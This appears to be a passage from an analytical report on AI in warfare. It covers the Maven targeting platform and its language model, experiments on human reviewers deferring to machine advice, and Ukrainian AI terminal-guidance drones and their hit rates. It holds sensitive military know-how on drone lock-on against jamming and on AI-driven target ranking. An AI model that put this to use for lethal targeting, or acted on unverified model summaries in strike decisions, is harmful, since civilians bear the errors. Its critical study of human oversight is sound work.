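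A force can also check targets in advance. Checking 13,000 targets at eight hours each would take 104,000 hours, which 200 people could finish in 65 working days. This is a sensible way to prepare for strikes on fixed sites, but files go out of date. In the Iranian town of Minab, a military building had become a school before US forces struck it on the first day of the war. If 1% of the 13,000 sites were no longer valid targets, the force would attack 130 sites by mistake.

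Fixed sites therefore need a short second check, using fresh evidence, just before the strike. At ten minutes each, checking 1,000 targets a day would take seven people on duty around the clock. It would also take drones or satellites to supply new pictures, and these may well be harder to find than the people.

### A language model among narrow parts

Since late 2024 Maven has also included a large language model, initially Anthropic's Claude. Users type a request in ordinary language and get either an answer drawn from the platform's data or a draft plan with a route, weapons and timing. Klare reports that commanders can ask for lists of a given type of target, such as radar stations or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that handles satellite intelligence, said a language model can also take in thousands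 of detections and find patterns over time. In Iran, according to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), AI tools helped synthesise intelligence, prioritise targets and put together strike packages.

An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. Cukor's percentages show roughly what that would involve. Suppose a job used to take 100 hours, with 97 for collecting data and three for analysis. A tenfold gain cuts it to ten hours, which still leaves the full three hours for analysis. If the further fivefold gain multiplies the first, the job takes two hours, less than the original analysis alone. A gain that large can't come only from removing clerical work, so either the software now does part of the analysis or people do less of it.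 These figures are rough, though, and the official may have meant something weaker.

A language model is also harder to test than the narrow components around it. A truck detector has one task, so testers can count how often it is wrong. A language model might be asked to summarise 40 reports, explain why a convoy stopped, or rank 300 buildings by importance, and the ranking has no agreed right answer. A false statement in a fluent summary also looks like the true ones, whereas a detector's false alarm may show up as a box around a rock. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* warns that a partly invented intelligence assessment could feed into a targeting recommendation that someone approves within seconds.

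The platform can prevent some of this by requiring the model to link every statement to the report or image it came from, so that a reviewer can open a few of the links. That works for a claim such as "three launchers at this site", but less well for omissions, because no link leads to a report that the model left out.

The surrounding software's permissions determine what the model can do. If it can only read data and write text, a person has to act on its answers. Palantir's products allow more. One lets users build assistants with access to an organisation's tools. In a 2023 demonstration of a planned workflow, an analyst questioned an assistant about the battlefield, received proposed courses of action and used the same interface to move parts of the plan forward. Each added permission makes the system less like a set of narrow components. An evaluator should ask for the list of permissions,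 since the label "decision support" doesn't specify them.

The model can also change while the rest of the platform stays the same. The Pentagon is replacing Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over how it may use the model. Any tests of Claude's summaries and rankings are weak evidence of how well its successor will perform, even if the screen looks identical.

### Ukraine, NATO and Britain

Other forces are building or buying similar platforms that draw on less data. NATO acquired a version of Maven in 2025. According to Chatham House, Ukraine's deputy defence minister said that year that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, identified targets and put them on a map. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that Ukraine also received a version of Maven, but that the Americans left out sensitive information and the most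 advanced functions, and it didn't supply precise targeting data. Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons.

These forces won't match the American pace just by acquiring the software. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment argues in Klonick, Feldstein and Patja (2026), *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming*, that AI targeting is "not a model you download". Besides a model, it requires surveillance, data pipelines and battle-management software. A small army with Maven and a dozen drones would have little data for the system to display.

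### Whether speed costs rigour

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". This is possible because analysts who no longer spend most of their day collecting data have more time to think about it, and they can compare a video with a radar return on one screen. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people.

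The benefit depends on what the force does with the time it saves. With the same software, 20 people on duty around the clock have almost five hours of staff time for each target if they handle 100 a day, but only 29 minutes if they handle 1,000. A commander who wants more targets can therefore use up all the time saved. An article published by Georgia Tech (2026) similarly argues that organisations, more than technology, explain why decision-support systems succeed or fail, and that AI can amplify an organisation's existing biases.

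Critics think the pressure is towards more targets. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" as people come to rely on the machine. Oliverio reported a similar concern from witnesses at the September 2026 congressional hearing, that AI reduces the time available to intervene. The witness list in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) included Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Feldstein, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir. The warning is reasonable, but it describes a risk, and the witnesses had no access to data on how long American reviewers take.

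Errors can also accumulate when components are connected. On Democracy Now!, the AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf discussed a report on how militaries chain algorithms together, each with its own flaws. If five chained components are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent and uncorrected, all five are right only 77% of the time. Human checks between components are supposed to catch these errors, but they are also the obvious thing to cut when a commander wants a shorter sensor-to-shooter time.

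There is little evidence from actual strikes. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so this kind of comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes in the campaign.

Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. Both friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly and the mistake was about who was in it,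 which could not be determined by detecting the vehicle sooner.

Speed can also distract leaders from whether the strikes are working. Former officials said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the systems had largely worked as programmed. Feldstein said in the same article that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Almost nine months after the strikes began, with well over 13,000 targets hit, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

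The claim about rigour could be tested if the platform logged which algorithm marked each target, who reviewed it, what evidence they opened and how many minutes they spent. It could do so because it handles targets from detection to damage check on one screen. Yet when people asked about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it couldn't determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press.

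## Approving a target: what experiments show about human review

Armed forces often respond to concerns about targeting software by pointing out that a person approves every strike. The protection this provides depends on how many of the software's mistakes that person catches. Several research teams have tested this in simulations, with mixed results, and the newest experiments include officer cadets and military personnel. Lay people often gave up correct answers when a machine disagreed with them. Cadets did so about half as often as similar civilians, and Israeli military personnel were warier of software than of human analysts.

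### What a useful check needs

To catch a wrong nomination, a reviewer needs evidence that the software didn't use, enough time to examine it, and enough skill to tell a rocket launcher from a farm truck. The reviewer must also be free to refuse, because evidence, time and skill give little protection if the commander punishes people who say no.

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* notes that discussion of the legal duty to verify targets has concentrated on operators' available time, knowledge and biases. But the software also determines what operators see. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one, from a "triage trap", in which the software has already filtered out the alternatives and presents a single "best" target. In the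 second case, even a careful reviewer can't weigh the alternatives.

### Giving up correct answers

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had people fly 12 simulated drone missions. On each mission, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol that meant either enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

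| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 US adults, online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last figure is worse than chance. The robot's humanlike manner had little effect. In the online experiment, people still reversed their decisions 65.1% of the time when a plain machine gave its verdicts in a text box, and military software looks much more like a text box than a talking robot.

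"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh word for this, because the participants had almost no way to find out that the advice was worthless. The symbol had gone, nobody told them which answers were right, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Suppose a person who is right 72% of the time believes that the machine is right 85% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the chance that the machine is right is

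(0.85 × 0.28) / (0.85 × 0.28 + 0.15 × 0.72) ≈ 0.69

so switching is the better bet. A machine that good would disagree on about four missions in 12, and this one disagreed on six, but few people would notice the difference. Their real mistake was to assume that the machine was competent without any evidence of it.

The experiment is therefore best read as a test of review without independent information. Some real reviewers are in that position, such as an officer who must judge whether a man belongs to an armed group from little more than the software's score. Participants were slightly less likely to reverse a correct answer than a wrong one, and slightly less likely to change "civilians" to "enemies" than the other way round. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedure, and they call for tests on people with relevant experience.

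### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports a larger experiment that gave people something they could check. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

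After each answer, most participants got a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. That figure includes cases where the adviser agreed with them, so the rate when it disagreed was presumably much higher. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with some background, and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make reviewers more willing to defer, although a change of answer can also be a correction.

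Horowitz and Kahn's experiment is good evidence of how people treat advice on a task they can barely do, but much weaker evidence about trained analysts. While practicing with no time limit and instant feedback, people got an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five right, when guessing would give 2.5. These scores cast doubt on their argument that the public can stand in for soldiers because fairly junior personnel would do this job and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently.

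### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier aircraft, where participants could check the advice against a guide, wrong AI advice led cadets to drop a correct answer about 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. Both figures adjust for differences such as sex, age and practice scores.

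Neither figure counts people who were already wrong before the advice arrived, because the machine's mistake only confirmed theirs. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right and the civilians 52%. If they were equally accurate on the easier test aircraft before seeing the advice, cadets finished with the right answer in about 69% of the cases where the machine was wrong, and civilians in about 34%. These estimates are rough and probably generous, since the practice rounds had no time limit. But they are closer to the share of the machine's errors that a reviewer stops, which is what a commander needs to know.

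The cadets also used information about the machine's quality. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser had been through extensive testing and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The civilians changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%.

The paper also reports "algorithm aversion", the rejection of good advice from a machine, in about 45% of trials for both groups. That number is probably misleading. The advice was right in about half the trials, so a 45% rate would mean that nearly nine in ten cadets rejected correct advice. Most of them had probably given the right answer already and had nothing to change.

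Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the cadets' better results but don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were better at the task and knew more about AI. They also took the test three years after the civilians, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. They are future officers in an introductory course, and their situation differs from that of a tired captain on a night shift.

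### Israeli military personnel

The experiments closest to real targeting come from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real decision-support system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest for strikes that would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detail about the intelligence.

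This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a computer, but it doesn't show that they catch its mistakes. If officers approve 80% of the strikes that analysts recommend and 70% of those that software recommends, they are averse to the software, but they could still be approving most of its wrong targets. Closing that gap is an improvement only if the extra strikes they approve are against valid targets. According to the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, which is encouraging but isn't the same as fewer errors.

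A nomination's chance of approval also seems to depend on who reviews it. According to a reader who summarised the paper in a comment on Schneier's post, approval rates were higher among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy. If so, recent events that make reviewers feel vengeful may also raise approval rates.

These results seem to conflict with the account of the officer who told Abraham that he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suspects. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, but the results and the officer's account could both be true. People in an experiment know that researchers are watching, and they have no superior pressing them for more targets. Shereshevsky himself calls the research "a single study with clear limitations".

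Kahn and colleagues also point out that standard procedures can require staff to trust software more than it deserves. The resulting errors come from the people who wrote the procedures, even if no operator is biased. Neither *Black Box Warfare* nor the aircraft tests can rule this out, because no participant was under orders to approve.

### Skill and fatigue

Professional skill helps people judge AI advice, but less than one might hope. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists relied only slightly less on wrong AI advice than on right advice. Those who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its good advice but less likely to keep their own correct judgments. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, ten studies described over-reliance or similar biases. In others, clinicians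 trusted the software too little or dismissed its alerts, and in some their trust collapsed after they saw it make a mistake.

In research summarised by Lancaster University, people judged whether faces were real or synthetic, with guidance labelled as coming from AI or from humans. Those with a positive view of AI seemed to be at greater risk of being misled by it. A unit that fills its review posts with its most enthusiastic AI users may therefore be choosing people who are more easily misled.

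*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested software that points out possible threats in undersea detection. The software didn't improve people's detection or classification of targets when they were alert. Fatigue made them more confident in their false alarms. If a commander asks a tired reviewer whether they are sure about a target, the reviewer may therefore sound more certain even when they are wrong.

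An article from West Point's Modern War Institute distinguishes acting on a wrong recommendation from failing to act because the system gave none. The aircraft experiments don't cover the second kind of error, such as when a reviewer doesn't look for children in a building because the software hasn't flagged any.

### Wrong targets among 1,000

Reviewers approve *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) wrong targets, where *N* is the number of nominations, *e* the share that are wrong, and *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. The table applies this formula to 1,000 nominations. The figures are invented, though the 70% in the first row is close to the estimate for West Point cadets on easy aircraft.

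| | Wrong nominations | Caught | Wrong targets approved | Valid targets refused | Share of all nominations refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful review | 100 | 70 | 30 | 45 | 11.5% |
| Review under time pressure | 100 | 40 | 60 | 45 | 8.5% |
| Almost automatic approval | 100 | 5 | 95 | 9 | 1.4% |
| Refusing one in ten at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10% |
| Better software, under time pressure | 50 | 20 | 30 | 48 | 6.8% |

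Time pressure raises the number of wrong targets here from 30 to 60, with no change in the software. In the last row, the developers have halved the software's error rate, but the force has used the whole gain to speed up review, so reviewers still approve 30 wrong targets.

Even that may be optimistic. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, since someone who has seen 200 correct nominations in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. Better software can therefore lower both *e* and *c*.

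### Unaided people make mistakes too

Removing the software would not necessarily make a force safer, because people working alone make many mistakes. Holbrook's students misidentified 28% of the targets before the robot gave any advice, and the cadets misidentified 23% of the practice aircraft. Rejecting a machine's assessment can also get people killed. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew overrode it.

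Whether deference helps or harms depends on how accurate the machine is. Suppose a reviewer is right 72% of the time and gives way in 58% of disagreements, whether or not their first answer was right. If the machine's advice is random, the reviewer's accuracy falls to about 59%. If the machine is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's, accuracy rises to about 82%, and a reviewer who always gave way would reach 90%. Discouraging deference would lower accuracy in the second case.

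This is a strong argument for tasks where someone can measure the machine's accuracy, such as telling one aircraft from another. Holbrook and colleagues accept it for narrow problems where AI clearly beats people, but doubt that it applies to judgments that depend on understanding a whole situation, or to cases where the truth is hard to establish. If a force assumes that everyone it kills was a combatant until someone proves otherwise, its records will make almost any targeting software look accurate.

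### Remedies and their evidence

Showing reviewers how uncertain the software is seems to help those who know how to use the information. The cadets adjusted when told how much testing the adviser had been through, while the civilians ignored it. The information also has to be right. The Air Force program that was 90% confident but correct only 25% of the time would have misled even reviewers who paid close attention to its confidence. Explanations don't always help. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The designs that worked best pushed people to verify the output themselves.

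A popular suggestion is to make people decide before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment on planning healthy meals in which techniques that force people to think analytically reduced overtrust. Yet their own participants decided first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. The participants in the aircraft experiments also decided first. Deciding first is probably worth doing, and it leaves a record of how often reviewers give way, but they still need evidence to fall back on when the machine disagrees.

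A unit could measure its reviewers' vigilance directly by planting errors for them to catch. Airport scanners already insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. A targeting platform could similarly show reviewers known farm trucks labelled as launchers, as long as the software blocks any strike on them. If a unit plants 20 errors a day and its reviewers catch 12, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. After a week at the same rate, it narrows to roughly 52% to 68%. None of the experiments described here tested planted errors, and the results would depend on how realistic the errors were, since reviewers may spot a clumsy fake and still miss a real mistake.

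Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if reviewers erred independently, because some mistakes are hard for everyone to catch. If two reviewers each caught 60% of wrong targets independently, together they would catch 84%. But if each catches 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half, each still catches 60% overall, while the pair catches only 75%. The second reviewer also shouldn't see the first one's verdict, because a trusted colleague can be as persuasive as a machine. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst whom the researchers described as thoroughly tested and trained.

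A limit on approvals per hour would protect the time reviewers need for the other remedies, but the evidence for it is indirect. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds gave them both less time and a worse view of the aircraft. These studies don't establish whether the limit should be five approvals an hour or 50. A force could set one by planting errors at different workloads and finding the point at which reviewers catch fewer of them.

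There is a second reason to want a limit. Shereshevsky and his colleague Yuval Shany argue that armies have never attacked every target the law allows, partly because they couldn't find them all, and that software removes this restraint. Even flawless reviewers would not replace that restraint, because every target they approved would be lawful.

### When approval has become a formality

The refusal rate alone is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches wrong targets. In the table above, a reviewer who refuses 10% of nominations at random has a refusal rate close to the careful reviewer's 11.5%, but lets through three times as many wrong targets. An auditor needs to know what the reviewer refused. The best evidence is the catch rate on planted errors, or on a random sample of approved targets that a separate team investigates from scratch.

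An auditor learns more from the time spent on each decision by comparing it with the file. If a nomination comes with three minutes of video and the typical approval takes 40 seconds, the reviewer isn't watching all of it. Times should also vary with the target. A reviewer who spends the same 40 seconds on an isolated launcher and on a family home is probably not weighing the difference. The auditor should look at individual times, because a few long reviews can raise the average even when a hundred others were very short. The auditor should also look at the busiest hours, such as those of the first day in Iran.

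Other patterns should show up in the logs of any platform that keeps them:

- Reviewers approve targets without opening any evidence except what the software used.
- Their first judgments, recorded before they see the advice, almost always change when the software disagrees.
- Approval rates stay the same as expected civilian harm rises. The Israeli participants became warier of the software in such cases, so a unit that doesn't has lost a caution that soldiers showed in an experiment.
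- Refusals become rarer towards the end of a shift, or after a commander asks for more targets.
- Superiors overturn most refusals, or move the people who refuse to other jobs.

The last pattern is the most serious because better screens and longer reviews won't fix it. It is also the easiest to miss. Reviewers who have learned that refusing is pointless will stop refusing, and the log will then look as if everyone in the unit agrees with the software.

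## Guiding a drone in its last seconds of flight: Ukraine

In Ukraine, the person who approves a strike is often the pilot of a small drone, who picks a target on live video. The drone may then fly its last few hundred metres without contact with anyone. Expensive missiles have had this kind of terminal guidance since the 1970s, according to *Killer Robots Are About to Fill Ukrainian Skies*. Ukrainian companies now sell a simple version for less than $100, and it fits drones the country builds by the million.

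Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says drones carry out about 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with explosives attached. Its pilot sees through its camera and steers it into the target.

### Why pilots lose the link

The main reason is jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out the drone's radio signal with noise. Russian troops put portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A drone flying at 72 km/h crosses that distance in 10 to 15 seconds, so its pilot loses control just when the drone has to aim. Without guidance, it crashes or carries on in a straight line, according to a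 July 2024 Reuters report in Kyiv Post. Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones in the same way.

A hill or building can also cut the link by coming between the pilot and the drone as it descends towards its target. Even when the link works, the signal can lag by two to three seconds. A truck moving at 50 km/h covers 28 to 42 metres in that time.

Another way to prevent jamming is to carry the video and the pilot's commands over a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) reports that Russia began using such drones widely in mid-2024, and that both armies turned to them while their software was still unreliable. A cable limits the drone's range, adds weight and can snag, but if it holds, the pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until impact. Anyone assessing a guidance module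 should therefore compare it with a cable as well as with an ordinary radio drone, since a cable prevents jamming without removing the pilot.

### From the pilot's choice to impact

CSIS describes two widely used Ukrainian products, the VGI-9 and a module from a company called The Fourth Law. An attack with such a system goes roughly like this:

1. The pilot flies towards the target area by video. If jamming cuts the link on the way, the VGI-9 can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side.
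2. The pilot finds a target and flips a switch. In The Fourth Law's system, a red square appears around the target.
3. One program follows the part of the image inside the square from frame to frame, while another flies the drone towards it.
4. As long as the link holds, the pilot can still make small corrections. In a test that WhoWhatWhy described in August 2025, the operator took back control and called off the attack just before impact.
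5. If the link fails, the drone flies on towards whatever is in the square.

The simplest version, called pixel-lock, follows a visual pattern and has no information about what a truck is. The Fourth Law's module adds a neural network that continually updates the target's outline, which should help when shadows or branches break up the pattern.

In October 2026, NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) described a test of the company's drone outside Kyiv. The pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, saw a red flash, and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew to the car by itself. Its computer takes over for the final 500 metres, which take 25 seconds at 72 km/h.

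*Ukranian Drones*, a report on the war in 2025, describes how a soldier with the call sign Lipa released a Bumblebee drone to attack a building that piloted drones had missed. The drone lost its signal on the way down but kept going and exploded against an outer wall. A second drone filmed the hit, but it was unclear whether anyone inside had been hurt.

A guidance module is a superhuman component when jamming prevents a human pilot from steering at all, but not in all conditions. CSIS notes that the VGI-9 will usually reach a tank but can't reliably hit a chosen weak spot, which a skilled pilot with a clear link may manage.

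The module also replaces only one of the pilot's skills. CSIS reports that people can learn to use these systems in 30 minutes to a day. That is enough time to learn how to operate the system, but not how to tell a military truck from a farmer's truck in a grainy video. An army that gives guided drones to many new operators may therefore hit its targets more often without choosing them any better.

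### Lock-on, recognition, navigation and search

Companies and journalists use "AI drone" for at least four different functions, and a person decides different things in each.

| Function | What the software does | What a person still decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock-on | Follows the object the pilot selected and steers into it | Which object to attack, and when. The pilot can cancel only while the link works |
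| Automatic target recognition | Marks objects in the video and labels them | Whether the label is right and whether to attack, if the drone waits for an answer |
| Navigation without satellites | Compares the ground below with stored images to work out the drone's position | The destination and route, before launch |
| Target search | Looks for objects of certain types, chooses one and attacks it | The area and the types of target, before launch |

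Only a drone with the last function is an autonomous weapon system. The other three functions can be parts of one. If a drone has both lock-on and recognition, a software update could make it an autonomous weapon system by removing the wait for the pilot's answer.

Automatic recognition uses detectors like those that search drone video for Project Maven, but runs them on a small chip inside the drone. The Ukrainian company ZIR trained its system on public data to recognise infantry, tanks, artillery, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. CSIS reports that the system locks on to targets from 1 km away. In October 2026 a Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a box around it when the pilot might not see it.

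This helps the pilot find targets but makes human approval a weaker check. Pilots who can't make out the object in the box have no evidence of their own about what it is, much like the people in Holbrook's experiment who had to judge a picture after its symbol had gone. They could fly the drone closer before deciding, but they might lose the link.

Recognition works best on large, distinctive objects in known places. During Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, drones used software trained on the shapes of particular aircraft. When signals dropped, the software steered the drones towards chosen points on the bombers, according to Dignitas Ukraine's *Are we anywhere near Skynet-like drones swarming the frontlines?*. Few civilian objects on a military airfield look like a strategic bomber, so success there is weak evidence of how well such software would work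 on a busy road.

A drone can navigate well without being able to choose a target. Ukraine's long-range drones may follow more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences, and some compare the ground below with stored satellite images. Yet operators of the Lyutyi, a drone credited with up to 80% of the successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, still fly most of the final approach by hand.

Small groups of drones running software from the company Swarmer also determine among themselves which one attacks first and when, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*. In 2024 Swarmer told Reuters that a human still had to approve the strikes.

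### Reported hit rates

The best-known hit rates include a forecast. In July 2024 Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, a technology accelerator set up by the Ukrainian government, told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30–50% of the time and that new pilots might manage only 10%. He predicted that AI-operated drones could reach about 80%. Later reports repeated these numbers together, which makes the 80% look like a measured result.

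CSIS reported that hit rates rose from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS doesn't make the systems, but its study relies heavily on interviews with Ukrainian officials and the companies that do, so it is only partly independent. Breaking Defense (2025) repeated CSIS's summary that hits become three or four times as likely, but CSIS's ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times.

The Fourth Law said in September 2025 that its module had made strikes two to four times as effective, Litnarovych reported for UNITED24 Media. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) put the gain at two to five times and cited preliminary data from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80%.

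The most useful figure comes from a customer, the Nemesis brigade. According to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, the module hit in all ten early trial launches, but the brigade then reported about 50% success in its first 20 combat uses. Ten hits in 20 is consistent with a true rate of about 27% to 73%. The true rate is therefore probably below the promised 80%, and the range overlaps with Makarchuk's figure for ordinary pilots. However, the brigade may have been attacking harder targets or still learning to use the module.

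These reports disagree partly because they start from different baselines. Makarchuk put the hit rate for most units at 30–50%, while CSIS's interviewees said that only highly skilled pilots reach that range and that most missions succeed 10–15% of the time. If guidance brings everyone to 80%, it doubles the hit rate of a pilot who was at 40% and multiplies that of a beginner who was at 10% by eight.

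The hit rate also depends on which drones are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough to lock on, and 48 hit. The module's success rate is 80%, counted from lock-on, but the unit's is 48%, counted from launch. This could explain part of the gap between makers' and users' figures. A Ukrainian developer complained in May 2025 that getting small drones within range of a target was a struggle, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

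Jamming also makes results hard to confirm, because it can cut the video before impact. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reports that NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, had sold over 15,000 units of its targeting software by late 2024 but could say only that three tanks were "definitely destroyed", along with many supply targets. If video shows 40 of 100 strikes hitting and 20 missing, but cuts out before the other 40 land, the true hit rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

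On this evidence, guidance probably helps a lot when the pilot is inexperienced or a jammer protects the target, and much less when a skilled pilot has a clear signal. A buyer should ask for results per drone launched, with unconfirmed strikes listed separately.

### What a better hit rate does to cost and volume

If each drone independently hits with probability *p*, a force needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. The table uses illustrative prices of $700 for a drone and $70 for a module. For comparison, CSIS gives $50 to $100 for The Fourth Law's module, and RBC-Ukraine says the module adds less than 10% to a typical drone's cost.

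| | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit | Cost per hit | Hits from $700,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No module, weak pilot or heavy jamming | 20% | 5 | 11 | $3,500 | 200 |
| No module, average of Makarchuk's range | 40% | 2.5 | 5 | $1,750 | 400 |
| Module, Nemesis brigade's rate | 50% | 2 | 4 | $1,540 | 455 |
| Module, promised rate | 80% | 1.25 | 2 | $963 | 727 |

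If a guidance module adds a tenth to a drone's price, raising the hit rate from 20% to 80% cuts the cost per hit by almost three-quarters, while raising it from 40% to 50% saves only 12%. The module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 20% to just over 22%, so Ukraine has good reason to buy it even if the makers exaggerate. CSIS reports that units often need one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine manually flown ones. Eight or nine drones per hit means a manual hit rate of 11–13%, near the bottom of CSIS's range.

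Assuming that each drone succeeds or fails independently is optimistic. A jammer or snowstorm that defeats the first drone will probably defeat the next four as well, so a force that expected to need two drones may use ten.

A force can use the higher hit rate to launch fewer drones or to hit more targets. In a war with no shortage of targets, an army will probably choose more hits. If operators choose the wrong object in 5% of the attacks that hit, the budget in the table pays for 10 hits on wrong targets at a 20% hit rate and about 36 at 80%.

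The module's price is unlikely to limit its spread. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Ukraine allocated about €30 billion to buy 9 million drones in 2026. Putting a $70 module on each drone would cost $630 million, or roughly 2% of that budget.

### From doubt in 2025 to wide use in 2026

Few drones had this guidance at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it made that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale. It cited the Ukrainian developer who called machine vision "raw" and said the drones had trouble following moving targets.

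That judgment seems to have been right at the time, but the situation soon changed. In September 2025 The Fourth Law and Vyriy, one of Ukraine's largest drone makers, announced mass production of an FPV drone with guidance as standard. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, expected most front-line drones to have similar guidance within six to nine months, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The following January, Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that both armies were fielding drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack alone.

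By July, Axe (2026) was arguing in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that terminal guidance had largely solved the jamming problem. He dated its large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones. Starting in the spring, the fixed-wing drones attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. NPR found in October that dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's drone. In November, Fuchs (2026) wrote in *KI am Schlachtfeld* that both sides were flying masses of drones, increasingly with the help of AI.

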